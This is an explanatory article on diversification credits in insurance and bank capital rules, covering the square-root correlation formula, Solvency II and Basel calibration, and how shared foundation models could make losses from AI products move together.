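# Diversification credit and common-mode failure in adding up AI risks

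## What a diversification credit is and why it depends on correlation

Banks and insurers must hold capital, meaning funds of their own that can absorb losses, so that they can still pay depositors and policyholders after a bad year. A diversification credit is a reduction in that capital for a firm that carries several risks at once. Suppose an insurer covers storm damage in one country and medical negligence in another, and each line of business would need 100 million euros of capital on its own. The insurer needs the full 200 million only if the worst year for storms is also the worst year for negligence claims. If the two risks are unrelated, that is very rare. The formula that regulators commonly use then sets the capital for the pair at about 141 million, and the 59 million reduction is the credit.

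The European Union's Solvency II Directive, which sets capital rules for insurers, writes this reasoning into law. The text published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, defines diversification effects as the reduction in risk exposure that arises because a better result on one risk can offset a bad result on another, where the two are not fully correlated. Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, calculates the credit for mortality risk in its *Life Insurance Capital Adequacy Test* (2023) by subtracting the requirement for the aggregate from the sum of the separate requirements. Many sources call the diversification credit the diversification benefit.

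The Joint Forum's *Developments in Modelling Risk Aggregation* (2010), a study by bank, securities and insurance supervisors, cites a 2007 industry survey in which estimates of the diversification credit ranged from 10 to 30 per cent of capital in banking and from 21 to 59 per cent in insurance. Part of that spread came from differences in method and part from differences in the correlations that firms assumed. The mix of business could not fully explain why those correlations differed.

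### From losses to a capital figure

A capital requirement is the amount of loss-absorbing funds that a regulator makes a firm hold against unexpected losses. An insurer already charges premiums and sets money aside for the claims it expects, so the capital is for years when losses are worse than expected. To set the amount, the regulator picks a risk measure, a rule that turns the range of possible losses into one sum of money.

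Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a firm has a stated probability of not exceeding over a stated period. Solvency II sets the probability at 99.5 per cent and the period at one year, according to EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*. If the estimate is right, losses should exceed the capital in no more than one year in 200. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, describes expected shortfall (ES) in its *Market risk terminology* as the average of all potential losses beyond the VaR. An example is the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of cases. The Committee has moved to ES for banks that use their own models of trading losses.

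VaR and expected shortfall can disagree about whether diversification helps. Suppose two independent loans of 100 each have a 0.4 per cent chance of total loss in a year. Each loan has a 99.5 per cent VaR of zero, since 99.6 per cent of years bring no loss. But the chance that at least one fails is just under 0.8 per cent, so the VaR of the pair is 100. Measured by VaR, the pair looks riskier than the two loans added together. Expected shortfall over the worst 0.5 per cent of years gives a more sensible result here. It is 80 for each loan, which adds up to 160, but only about 100 for the pair.

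The stand-alone requirement is the capital that one risk would need if the firm had no other. These requirements are the figures that get added up, and they are 100 million each for the storms and the negligence claims. The size of the diversification credit depends on correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities move together along a straight line. At 1, they rise and fall together in fixed proportion. At 0, they have no straight-line relation. Below 0, one tends to improve as the other gets worse, which is how a hedge works.

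For two risks with stand-alone requirements C₁ and C₂ and correlation r, the usual formula for the capital of the pair is

√(C₁² + C₂² + 2rC₁C₂)

The formula comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. If a loss follows that curve, its 99.5 per cent VaR, measured from the average loss, is always about 2.58 standard deviations, so capital is proportional to the standard deviation. The variance of the sum of two losses (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of their variances plus 2r times the product of their standard deviations. Multiplying this by 2.58 squared and taking the square root gives the formula. For two requirements of 100, the total is 141 at a correlation of 0, 158 at 0.25 and 184 at 0.7. At a correlation of 1 it is 200, so there is no credit.

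With more than two risks, the firm needs a correlation matrix, a table with one number for each pair. EIOPA's *Study on Diversification in Internal Models* (2024) gives the general rule: for every entry in the table, multiply the two requirements together and by their correlation, then add up the products and take the square root. Each risk is also paired with itself, at a correlation of 1. *On a capital allocation principle coherent with the Solvency 2 standard formula* (2018) notes that the rule is exact for the normal distribution and its relatives, the centred elliptical distributions. Real losses are often lopsided, with many small claims and a few enormous ones, and a single coefficient may be a poor guide to whether the enormous ones arrive together. The formula is still the natural place to start because it shows exactly where the credit comes from.

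### Why adding more risks stops helping

Now let a firm hold N risks, all with the same stand-alone requirement C, and let every pair have the same correlation r. Under the square root there are N terms of C², one for each risk with itself, and N(N−1) terms of rC², one for each ordered pair of different risks. The capital for the whole is therefore C√(N + N(N−1)r). The sum of the stand-alone requirements is NC. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the summed capital that the firm still has to hold:

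√((1 + (N−1)r) / N)

Bruneton (2011), in *Copula-based Hierarchical Aggregation of Correlated Risks*, reaches the same expression for normal losses using expected shortfall instead of VaR. The confidence level cancels out, so a regulator who set a higher one would require more capital but allow the same percentage credit.

The expression under the root equals r + (1−r)/N, which shows the limit on diversification. Each loss can be thought of as having two parts. One part is specific to that risk and accounts for a fraction 1−r of its variance. The other comes from something all the risks share and accounts for the remaining fraction r. As the firm adds risks, the specific parts average out, and their contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The shared part does not average out because it is the same for every risk. So for any positive r, the ratio falls towards √r but never below it, however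 many risks the firm takes on.

Another way to put the result is as an effective number, the number of independent risks that would give the same averaging effect:

N / (1 + (N−1)r)

The ratio is one divided by the square root of this number. As N grows, the effective number climbs towards 1/r and stops there.

| Correlation r | Number of risks N | Capital as a share of the stand-alone sum | Effective number |
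|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 31.6% | 10 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.2% | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 57.0% | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 50.1% | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 85.4% | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 83.7% | 1.4 |

When the risks are independent, going from ten to a thousand cuts the required share by a factor of ten. At a correlation of 0.25, the same increase only lowers the share from 57 per cent to 50, so a thousand risks earn about the same credit as four independent ones. At 0.7, adding the 990 risks lowers the share by less than two percentage points.

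Very small correlations matter too when N is large. With a thousand risks and a correlation of only 0.01, the firm must hold 10.5 per cent of the stand-alone sum, more than three times what it would hold under independence. An analyst with data on one pair of risks would need about 40,000 joint observations to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero. Pooling the evidence from many pairs helps, but a firm that assumes independence because it has found no correlation may badly underestimate the capital it needs.

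The way a firm groups its risks can change the credit just as much. Large insurers often combine risks in stages, starting with a few similar ones and then combining the resulting groups until they cover the whole company. Bruneton calculated the credit for 1,024 equal risks with a correlation of 0.4 at every stage. Combining them in twos produces a credit of about 83 per cent of the summed capital, and combining them in fours about 77 per cent. If the firm combines all 1,024 in one step, the formula above gives 37 per cent. The single risks are equal in all three calculations, but the meaning of the 0.4 changes. After the first stage it describes how group totals move together, and two large totals can have a correlation of 0.4 even when the single risks inside them are only faintly related. When the firm combines risks in twos, a risk in one half of the company and a risk in the other have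 an average correlation of less than 0.02. Bruneton finds this reasonable for an earthquake in Japan and a malpractice claim in Britain, but it would be much less reasonable for a thousand businesses that all run the same software.

Finance has already lost a lot of money by counting borrowers when it should have counted the causes of their losses. The Joint Forum distinguishes risk specific to one borrower, which a lender can dilute by adding borrowers, from risk that comes through common drivers such as interest rates, which a lender can reduce only by spreading across different drivers. Before the crisis of 2007, banks packaged large pools of mortgages into bonds, and people often justified the high credit ratings of the safest slices by the variety of loans in the pool. But those loans could share a region or a set of lending practices, and the Joint Forum observes that this common exposure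 often went unrecognised.

### Foundation models and common-mode failure

The shared part of AI losses depends a good deal on how companies build their products. Many build them on a foundation model, a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge amount of text, and often images or computer code. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program compares the prediction with what came next. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the error a little smaller. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the text already contains the right answers. In the second stage, the developer tunes the model on narrower material, such as sample answers, human ratings and tasks with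 checkable results, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. A company selling a product may then tune a copy further on its own documents. Or it may leave the weights alone, write a page of instructions and send each customer's question to the developer's servers, so a tool for drafting contracts and a chatbot for handling refunds can run on the same weights.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) explains that a foundation model takes so many resources to build that its developer must reuse it repeatedly to recover the cost. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that only well-resourced organisations can create the most advanced models, which limits the number of such models, and that developers draw on heavily overlapping training data. A firm that buys from two developers may therefore not have two independent risks.

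Common-mode failure, which engineers also call common-cause failure, is the failure of several systems at once from one shared cause. In a section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Creel, Card, Wang and colleagues compare a fault in a foundation model to a defect in a part that many cars or aircraft use. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) lists several possible causes: errors that pass from the model into the products built on it, a provider's decision to cut off access, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data. If an insurer has a thousand policies on products that share a model, any one of these events could lead to claims on many of them.

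The correlation can still be below 1. The same fault in the same model might lead to a negligence suit against the law firm that uses it to draft contracts but cost the retailer with the refund chatbot nothing, because the two firms ask different things of the model, check its output differently and have promised different things to their customers. Creel and colleagues write that homogenization, their word for this growing sameness, is not inevitable, and they call for research on how far similar training data leads to uniform failures in the adapted models. Each deployment has some variation of its own, and the size of the credit depends on how much.

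It is unclear whether AI risks vary independently enough to earn a diversification credit, or whether anyone could show that they do. The capital formulas work only on losses in money, so this section assumes that these losses can be priced, although some people dispute that every AI harm can be. If the common correlation were 0.25, a large and varied book of AI risks could earn a credit of about half its summed capital. At 0.7, it could earn about a sixth. Choosing between such figures requires evidence. According to EIOPA's *Diversification effects*, an insurer that uses its own model under Solvency II must justify its diversification assumptions empirically. This is demanding even for familiar risks. The supervisors whom the Joint Forum surveyed accepted that opportunities for diversification exist, but doubted that financial firms could measure the benefit reliably.

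## How Solvency II combines an insurer's risks

An EU insurer can earn a diversification credit without measuring how its own risks move together, because Solvency II offers a standard formula with correlations that are written into law and are the same for every insurer that uses it. An insurer can instead use an internal model, which is its own simulation of the coming year's losses, but only if its supervisor approves. Regulators have struggled to find enough evidence for the correlations in the standard formula, as have insurers for their internal models.

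### From single risks to one requirement

The insurer first works out a stand-alone requirement for each narrow risk, such as a fall in share prices or a rise in death rates. Often the regulation prescribes a shock. The standard shock for shares listed in developed countries is a fall of 39 per cent, adjusted for recent market movements, according to a briefing by the law firm Ashurst. The insurer revalues its assets and liabilities as if the fall had just happened, and the requirement is the resulting drop in its own funds. For some other risks, the insurer puts figures such as its premium income into a formula. Each shock or formula is meant to match the 99.5 per cent VaR over one year, according to EIOPA's *The underlying assumptions in the standard formula for the Solvency Capital Requirement* (2014), and the final total has to meet the same standard.

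The insurer then combines related risks into modules. The non-life module, for example, contains premium and reserve risk (the danger that claims cost more than the insurer charged or set aside for them) and catastrophe risk. The *Solvency II Calibration Paper* (2010), from EIOPA's predecessor, CEIOPS, recommended a correlation of 0.25 between the two. If their separate capital requirements are 82 and 40, the square-root formula gives a combined requirement of about 100.

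The insurer may have done the same calculation several times earlier. EIOPA explains that, for earthquakes, the formula divides France into 92 zones and Belgium into nine. The insurer combines the zones into a figure for each country, then the countries into a figure for Europe, before adding other kinds of catastrophe.

At the top level there are five main modules, and the insurer combines them with the same square-root rule:

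√(Σ ρij · SCRi · SCRj)

Here SCRi (for Solvency Capital Requirement) is the requirement for module i, and ρij is the correlation between modules i and j. The Directive fixes these correlations:

| | Market | Health | Default | Life | Non-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Health | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Default | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Life | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
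| Non-life | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Market risk comes from changes in the prices of shares, bonds, property and currencies. Default risk is the risk that reinsurers, banks and others who owe the insurer money fail to pay. Its correlation of 0.5 with non-life risk is the highest in the table. The two might occur together because, after a major storm, both the insurer and its reinsurers have large claims to pay.

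Suppose each of the five modules has a capital requirement of 100. In units of 100², the five modules paired with themselves contribute 5. Of the ten pairs of different modules, seven have a correlation of 0.25, one has 0.5 and two have zero, for a sum of 2.25. Each pair counts twice, so the total under the square root is 9.5 and the combined requirement is about 308. This is about 38 per cent less than the simple sum of 500, and that reduction is the diversification credit. The effective number of risks is about 2.6. The insurer's total credit is larger when measured against the sum of all the narrow risks, because it has already taken credit inside each module.

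The size of the credit depends heavily on how evenly the risk is spread across the modules. Under the same correlations, an insurer with the same total of 500, but with 400 in market risk and 25 in each of the other modules, would need about 429, a credit of 14 per cent.

Operational risk, which covers losses from failed processes, people and systems, gets no credit at all. The insurer adds it after taking the square root. If it came to 100 in the first example, the requirement would rise from 308 to 408. Had the formula treated it as a sixth module with a correlation of 0.25 to each of the others, the total would have been 361. An insurer's own losses from a faulty AI system would normally fall under this heading, whereas claims from customers whose AI systems had failed would fall under non-life risk. (The last steps of the formula also allow for such things as deferred taxes, which can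 reduce the requirement.)

Building the total in stages loses detail about how risks interact. Once the insurer has reduced its non-life business to one figure, the formula uses a single number for the link between everything in that module and everything in the market module. EIOPA describes this kind of structure as assuming walls between the risks. It gives the example of longevity, the risk that pensioners live longer than expected. Longer lives cost the insurer more when interest rates are low, because it then has to set aside more today for each future payment, but the formula leaves out that interaction. An event that caused liability claims, brought down a reinsurer and hit share prices would affect three modules, and the formula would allow for this only through the three fixed correlations between them.

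### How regulators chose the correlations

The square-root rule is exact only for the normal distribution and closely related distributions. EIOPA accepts that insurers' losses usually do not follow these distributions, partly because reinsurance caps some losses at a fixed amount, and it concludes that linear correlation is inappropriate in many circumstances. The standard formula still uses the square-root rule, with ρ chosen to try to compensate for the rule's faults.

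Let X and Y be two losses, each measured from its average. EIOPA's rule is to choose the ρ that makes this error as small as possible:

|VaR(X+Y)² − VaR(X)² − VaR(Y)² − 2ρ · VaR(X) · VaR(Y)|

The regulator starts from the capital the two risks need together and works backwards to the ρ that would produce it. This ρ may be quite different from the correlation a statistician would calculate from the same data, and it may not exist at all. Each of the two loans in the previous section had a VaR of zero while the pair had a VaR of 100, and no value of ρ gives 100 when both individual VaRs are zero.

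The rule also requires the regulator to know VaR(X+Y), which the formula is meant to estimate. CEIOPS acknowledged that in most cases the standard formula has no explicit distribution for either risk or for their dependence, so nobody can calculate the combined VaR directly. The answer would also differ between insurers, since the same fall in share prices harms some portfolios more than others. With more than two risks, getting each pair right separately is not enough.

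A ρ of zero can be wrong even for independent risks. CEIOPS took two independent losses with slightly skewed distributions and supposed that reinsurance capped each at 0.2. Each loss reaches the cap in about 2 per cent of years, so its 99.5 per cent VaR is exactly 0.2. In CEIOPS's simulation, the VaR of the two together was about 0.34. The formula gives only 0.28 with a ρ of zero, and needs a ρ of 0.445 to match the simulation. If the cap is 0.3, the right ρ is negative. The best matrix entry for two independent risks can therefore depend on a particular firm's reinsurance contracts, which a regulator writing one matrix for the whole of Europe cannot know.

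CEIOPS advised that a low correlation was acceptable for risks that it believed to be independent but whose distributions it did not know, and EIOPA later repeated the advice. The low correlation allows for error in the formula, which could make the result too high or too low. Regulators have not used it everywhere. They set the correlation to zero between life and non-life risk and between health and non-life risk.

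CEIOPS had its best data on market risk, and it was working just after the financial crisis. In 2008 the MSCI World index of shares fell by 40 per cent and American house prices by 19 per cent. The pound lost 24 per cent against the euro, and yields on ten-year German government bonds fell by 30 per cent in the second half of the year. Risks that had shown little correlation in ordinary times caused losses at the same time. CEIOPS concluded that investors had only limited scope to offset these losses with gains elsewhere.

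To check its proposed matrix, CEIOPS modelled a typical European insurer whose stand-alone requirements for market risk added up to 100. Shares accounted for 39, interest rates for 29 and credit spreads for 11, with the rest in property, currencies and heavy exposure to single borrowers. (A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays compared with a government, and when it widens the company's bonds lose value.) CEIOPS applied twelve years of market movements to this insurer. The 99.5 per cent VaR was 82.5, close to the 83.7 that the proposed matrix gave. The matrix from an earlier trial of the rules gave 61.9, a credit of 38 per cent, which was more than twice the 17.5 per cent that the data supported.

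The matrix that became law gives more diversification credit than the one CEIOPS tested. For an insurer that loses money when interest rates fall, it produces a total of about 76.5, using the same stand-alone figures, the entries Ashurst reproduces and the current correlation of 0.5 between interest rates and spreads. Most of the gap between that and 82.5 comes from exposure to single borrowers. CEIOPS wanted a correlation of 0.5 between this risk and the other market risks, but the law sets it at zero. The evidence for the higher figure was weak, because CEIOPS had only simulated data for that risk. It also acknowledged that a twelve-year period gives a lot of weight to one crisis.

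For single pairs of risks, CEIOPS looked at the extremes of the data. It compared yearly changes in share prices and interest rates, took the worst one in 200 observations, 38 in all, and calculated how many a simulation would put in the same region. The simulation put two there with no correlation, 38 with a correlation of 0.5 and 123 with a correlation of 0.9. The match at 0.5 is less solid than it looks, because a few decades of data can contain thousands of yearly changes only if the years overlap, so the 38 observations may come from very few separate crises.

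The link also made economic sense, because central banks usually cut interest rates when share prices collapse, as they did after 2001 and in 2008. A life insurer that has promised fixed payments far into the future then loses money on its shares while the present cost of its promises rises. An insurer that loses mainly when rates rise does not have this problem. CEIOPS therefore recommended a correlation of 0.5 for insurers that lose from falling rates and zero for those that lose from rising rates, though it admitted that it had much less data for the second case.

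CEIOPS had no suitable database for life and health insurance, so it relied on expert opinion. For example, it chose a correlation of −0.25 between mortality risk and longevity risk. The correlation is negative because when people die sooner than expected, the insurer pays more on life policies and less on pensions. The two effects could cancel out completely for a single customer who held both products. But life policies tend to cover younger people and pensions older ones, and a change in death rates may affect only one of the groups.

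CEIOPS put private equity, commodities, hedge funds and emerging-market shares into a category called "other equity". It thought that holding several of these probably reduced risk, but that the benefit was low and hard to calibrate, so it proposed adding their requirements together without a diversification credit, as if the correlation were 1. It did, however, cite the small benefit among its reasons for setting a single shock of 55 per cent for the whole category, when its separate estimates ranged from 23 per cent for hedge funds to 69 per cent for private equity. It also allowed a correlation of 0.75 between this category and ordinary listed shares.

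Regulators left some risks out of the formula because data was even scarcer. EIOPA gives the example of damage to an insurer's reputation, where there is too little information on past cases to calibrate a requirement for the whole market. So regulators have responded to a lack of evidence in different cases by assuming a low positive correlation, by simply adding risks together, and by setting no capital charge.

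CEIOPS's *Summary of Comments on Consultation Paper 74* records insurers' strong objections to the proposed correlations. The CEA, then the European insurers' federation, calculated that the new correlations alone would raise the basic requirement by 25 per cent, and warned that firms would have less reason to spread their investments. The Association of British Insurers doubted that the evidence would pass the tests that supervisors set for internal models. In response, CEIOPS did more statistical work, including the test on the typical insurer, and reduced the correlation between property and spread risk from 0.75 to 0.5. It also pointed out that it had chosen its numbers to minimise the formula's error, so they did not have to equal measured correlations and were not a benchmark for internal models.

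The insurers had a point about the standard of proof. Some cells in the standard formula's correlation matrices rest on a few crises or on a panel's judgement, and a firm could not expect to win approval for its own model on that evidence. But a regulator who writes a standard formula has to put a number in every cell, even without good data.

### The change to interest-rate and spread risk

Setting these correlations still leaves room for judgement, as a recent amendment shows. CEIOPS had recommended a correlation between interest rates and credit spreads of 0.5 if the insurer loses from falling rates and zero if it loses from rising ones, the same as for interest rates and shares. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269, which the European Commission adopted in October 2025, reduces the 0.5 for credit spreads to 0.25. It doesn't change the zero, or the correlations of interest rates with shares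 and property.

Ashurst reports that EIOPA re-examined the data and found that the largest falls in interest rates did not coincide with the largest widening of spreads. The European Commission also wanted the review to free capital for insurers to put into productive investments, and the explanatory memorandum in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) lists the lower correlation among the measures for capital relief. EIOPA's finding is a good reason for the change whatever the Commission's aims were, but a government that wants more investment has an interest in finding that risks are less correlated than it used to think.

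The amount of relief depends on the insurer. If interest-rate risk and spread risk each require 100 of capital and there is no other market risk, the market requirement falls from 173 to 158, almost 9 per cent. For the typical insurer in CEIOPS's test, which held far more in shares, it would fall only from about 76.5 to 75.4. The effect on the insurer's total requirement is smaller still, because the top-level formula then combines market risk with the insurer's other risks.

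Lexis+'s *Solvency II* confirms that the new number applies from 30 January 2027. Insurers use 0.5 until then. The date had not changed by July 2026, when MLex's *Final rules under insurance framework review issued by EU insurance regulator* (2026) reported that EIOPA had completed its part of the wider package of rules.

### What an insurer with its own model must show

An insurer that finds the standard formula a poor fit can ask to use an internal model for all or some of its risks. It can then choose its own risk categories, correlations and method of combining risks. Some insurers still use a correlation matrix. Others simulate all their risks at once, or let several lines of business depend on a common driver. For instance, if high inflation raises the cost of repairing both cars and buildings, the model can draw one inflation rate for each simulated year and use it for both.

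Article 121(5) of the Directive allows an internal model to take account of dependence within and between categories of risk, on condition that the supervisor is satisfied with the system for measuring diversification. Article 234 of the Delegated Regulation sets out when such a system is adequate. EIOPA lists the conditions, and the insurer must meet all of them:

- The system identifies the key variables that drive the dependence between risks.
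- It takes into account any non-linear dependence and any lack of diversification in extreme scenarios.
- It takes into account any limits on diversification that come from ring-fenced funds or matching adjustment portfolios, and the characteristics of the model's risk measure.
- The insurer justifies the assumptions behind the system on an empirical basis.

The first condition requires a firm that has found a correlation of 0.2 in its records to explain what makes the two risks move together, because the link may change when the cause does. The condition on extreme scenarios matters because the capital requirement depends on a year so bad that it should come only once in two centuries, and a correlation matrix that fits nineteen years out of twenty may be badly wrong for that year. Ring-fenced funds and matching adjustment portfolios are pools of assets that an insurer sets apart for particular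 policies. A surplus in one pool may not be available to pay for losses elsewhere, so an insurer can get little diversification credit for two risks even when they are statistically independent.

The empirical condition is probably the hardest to meet. EIOPA lists the lack of data and firms' reliance on expert judgement instead among the main difficulties in measuring diversification under stress. The rules allow expert judgement, but the insurer has to justify it. Supervisors may also ask for tests of the correlations, stress scenarios, an analysis of the extremes and reasons for the structure of the model. How much they ask for depends on the nature, scale and complexity of the dependence.

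### How much approved models differ

EIOPA launched a study in October 2020 to measure how much diversification credit insurers got from these models. It collected simulated profits and losses for the end of 2019 in two rounds. The first round covered broad categories such as market and life risk, using data from 88 individual insurers. The second covered the narrower risks within those categories, using data from 99. The insurers belonged to groups from 12 member states, and some groups also sent figures for the group as a whole. EIOPA left out diversification between countries and between companies in the same group. It published the results in January 2024.

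A simple comparison of credits would have been unfair, because an insurer with nearly all its risk in one category cannot earn much credit however low its correlations are. One of EIOPA's solutions is the equivalent correlation. This is the single number that would reproduce an insurer's credit if it stood in every off-diagonal cell of the matrix. Let D be the insurer's diversified requirement as a share of the stand-alone sum, and let H be the sum of the squared shares of its risks, a common measure of concentration. The equivalent correlation is then

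(D² − H) / (1 − H)

In the example with five equal modules, D² is 0.38 and H is 0.2, so the equivalent correlation is 0.225. For the insurer with 400 of its 500 in market risk, it is about 0.25. Although the first insurer's credit was 38 per cent and the second's was 14 per cent, their equivalent correlations are close because they make almost the same assumptions about dependence.

EIOPA used the joint quantile exceedance to study extreme years, which the equivalent correlation does not measure separately. The exceedance is the share of simulated years in which two risks both go beyond a chosen threshold. If the threshold marks the worst 20 per cent of outcomes for each risk, both will go beyond it in 4 per cent of years when the risks are independent, and in 20 per cent when they always move together. The measure depends only on the ranking of the years, so a few enormous losses cannot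 distort it.

The measure gets less reliable as the threshold rises. At the 99.5 per cent level, two independent risks exceed it together in one simulated year out of 40,000, so even a large simulation contains very few cases. In one EIOPA example, a model had no joint losses beyond the 97th percentile for a particular pair of risks. Independent risks should produce such losses in about one year out of 1,100, so a supervisor would want to know why there were none. Reinsurance may be part of the answer, since the losses are measured after reinsurance has paid.

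In its most direct test, EIOPA swapped the insurers' dependence models, which specify how risks are linked. It kept each insurer's own distribution of losses for every risk, replaced its dependence model with another insurer's, and recalculated the capital requirement. It repeated this for all the comparable insurers. For life insurers and insurance groups, the choice of dependence model changed the requirement by 15 to 20 per cent on average. The differences were smallest among reinsurers. *Comparative Study on diversification in internal models* (2024), EIOPA's results page, describes the dispersion as sizeable even for firms with similar business profiles.

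Some of the dispersion may come from the method. EIOPA had to fit very different models into standard categories, and some insurers had only one other firm to swap with. As a check, it looked at companies within the same insurance group, which often share a way of modelling dependence, and got consistent results for 14 of 17 groups. National supervisors followed up the unusual cases and could explain most of them by the insurer's mix of risks, its modelling choices or the assumptions in EIOPA's own analysis. These explanations do not show which model is right. In the example with five equal modules, a change of 15 to 20 per cent in the requirement of 308 would be 46 to 62, or about a quarter to a third of the credit. Supervisors had approved all of these models, and insurers had been recording most of the risks in them for decades.

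## How the Basel rules limit diversification in banks

Under the Basel framework, a bank calculates separate requirements for credit risk (borrowers who fail to repay), market risk and operational risk, then adds them together, as the Joint Forum describes. The framework has no correlation matrix across these main categories of risk. If each requirement is 100, the bank needs 300. The square-root formula, with the correlation of 0.25 that Solvency II uses for most pairs of modules, would require about 212.

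Banks get a diversification credit within market risk and within credit risk, but the rules limit it differently in each. The structure of the formula for loans also largely fits a portfolio of AI products that run on one model.

### The standardised approach to market risk

A bank that trades shares, bonds, currencies or commodities can calculate its market risk with a formula set by the Basel Committee. The bank first measures how much it would gain or lose if a given price or interest rate moved slightly. Opposite positions in exactly the same thing cancel out. It then multiplies each net figure by a risk weight the Committee sets for that kind of price or rate. The result, a weighted sensitivity, is positive if the bank gains when the price rises and negative if it loses.

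Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the bank sorts these figures into buckets of similar items, such as all the maturities of one currency's interest rates. Each bucket belongs to one of seven risk classes, which include shares, commodities and foreign exchange. The bank uses the square-root rule and prescribed correlations to combine the figures in each bucket, and then combines the buckets in each class in a similar way. It adds the class totals together with no diversification credit.

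The correlations might rise or fall in a crisis, so the bank has to do the whole calculation three times:

- The medium scenario uses the prescribed correlations.
- The high scenario multiplies them by 1.25, up to a maximum of 1.
- The low scenario replaces each correlation ρ with 0.75ρ or 2ρ − 1, whichever is larger.

The expression 2ρ − 1 applies only to correlations above 0.8. It keeps the correlation between two nearly identical positions high in the low scenario, where 0.99 falls only to 0.98.

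Suppose a bank has two positions in one bucket, each with a weighted sensitivity of 100, and the prescribed correlation is 0.6. The requirement depends on whether the bank has bought both or has bought one and sold the other as a hedge:

| Scenario | Correlation | Both bought | One bought, one sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.45 | 170 | 105 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 179 | 89 |
| High | 0.75 | 187 | 71 |

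Each bank must hold capital equal to its largest result. That is 187 for the bank that bought both, because it is at risk if the two prices fall together, and 105 for the hedged bank, because it is at risk if they stop moving together.

A bank with both kinds of position adds up all its risks within each scenario before comparing the totals. If it has the first pair in shares and the second in commodities, again with a correlation of 0.6, the totals are 275, 268 and 258. It holds the largest, 275, which is less than the 292 it would need if it took the worst scenario for each pair separately.

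This scaling protects the bank against moderate errors in the correlations. It helps much less when the prescribed figure is far too low, since 0.2 rises only to 0.25 in the high scenario and zero stays at zero. If two risks share a cause that nobody has noticed, their prescribed correlation is probably low, and the scaling adds least to low correlations.

### Internal models and the half-and-half rule

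A bank can also ask its supervisor for permission to use its own model of trading losses. The Joint Forum notes that under the earlier Basel II rules, such a model could use whatever correlations the bank found in its data, both within and across the main types of market risk. The newer standard is stricter. According to Management Solutions' *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, one of the reform's three main aims is to limit the capital savings from hedging and diversification.

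The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* uses expected shortfall over the worst 2.5 per cent of cases. The bank has to calibrate it to a period of stress, namely the twelve months since at least 2007 that would have hurt its present portfolio most. It calculates a diversified figure D, in which all prices and rates move together as the model predicts. It then calculates a separate figure for each of five classes (interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads) while holding everything else constant, and adds the five to get S. The requirement is half of each:

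½D + ½S = S − ½(S − D)

S − D is the model's diversification credit across the classes, so the bank gets exactly half of it. Suppose the five separate figures are 100 each, so S is 500, and D is 250. The model's credit is 250, but the bank gets only 125 of it and must hold 375. If a better model reduced D to 200, the requirement would fall only to 350. Even if D were zero, meaning no risk remained after diversification, the bank would have to hold 250.

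Five equal and independent risks of 100 each give a diversified figure of about 224 and a requirement of 362. The ordinary square-root formula would also give 362 if every pair of risks had a correlation of about 0.4, so the rule treats independent classes as if they were fairly closely related.

The rule is useful because nobody has to decide how far to trust a particular model. That also makes it unfair to banks with excellent evidence, which lose half of their diversification credit just as banks with poor evidence do. Within each class, a bank can still use its own correlations in full.

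The half-and-half rule covers only risks with enough good price data to model. For each other risk, the bank must use a stress scenario, and if it can't produce one that the supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss. The bank may still assume zero correlation between some of these risks, such as company-specific changes in credit spreads, if it can show the supervisor that this is appropriate. Banks usually do this by removing market-wide, sector and regional movements and testing whether the remaining movements are correlated. An insurer of AI products could try something similar by removing the losses that come from a shared model and testing whether the remaining losses are correlated.

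### The single-factor formula for credit risk

For loans, many large banks use the internal ratings-based approach. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of default within a year (PD) and the share of the loan it would lose in a default (LGD). The regulator supplies the formula and the correlations.

The formula imagines that each borrower has a financial condition A with two parts:

A = √R · M + √(1 − R) · e

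M is the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and e is the borrower's own luck. M and e are independent and standard normal. The borrower defaults if A falls below a threshold, which is set so that the probability of default is PD. R is the asset correlation, the correlation between the values of A for any two borrowers.

Once M is known, only the borrowers' separate luck remains, so their defaults are independent. In a very large pool of similar loans, the share that defaults will then be almost exactly

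N( (G(PD) − √R · M) / √(1 − R) )

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The regulator sets M at −3.09, a state of the economy so bad that a worse one should come only once in a thousand years. The capital for each euro lent is LGD times the difference between this stressed default rate and PD. Pricing and provisions should already cover the PD part, the defaults that the bank expects. (Loans to companies also get an adjustment for maturity.)

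The Basel rules set R at 0.15 for home mortgages and 0.04 for credit cards. For most companies it lies between 0.12 and 0.24, and a company with a 1 per cent chance of default gets about 0.19. The table shows the effect of R on borrowers with that chance of default, if the bank would lose 45 per cent of each defaulted loan:

| Asset correlation R | Share defaulting in the stressed year | Capital per 100 lent |
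|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.04 | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| 0.19 | 14% | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 18.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 44.6 |

With no shared factor, a large enough pool of loans needs no capital for unexpected losses. With an asset correlation of 0.19, the default rate in the stressed year is fourteen times the normal one. Yet the correlation between defaults is only about 0.02. Two of these borrowers would both default in about three years out of 10,000, compared with one in 10,000 if they were independent. Looking only at pairs of borrowers could therefore easily miss how sharply defaults rise across the pool in a stressed year.

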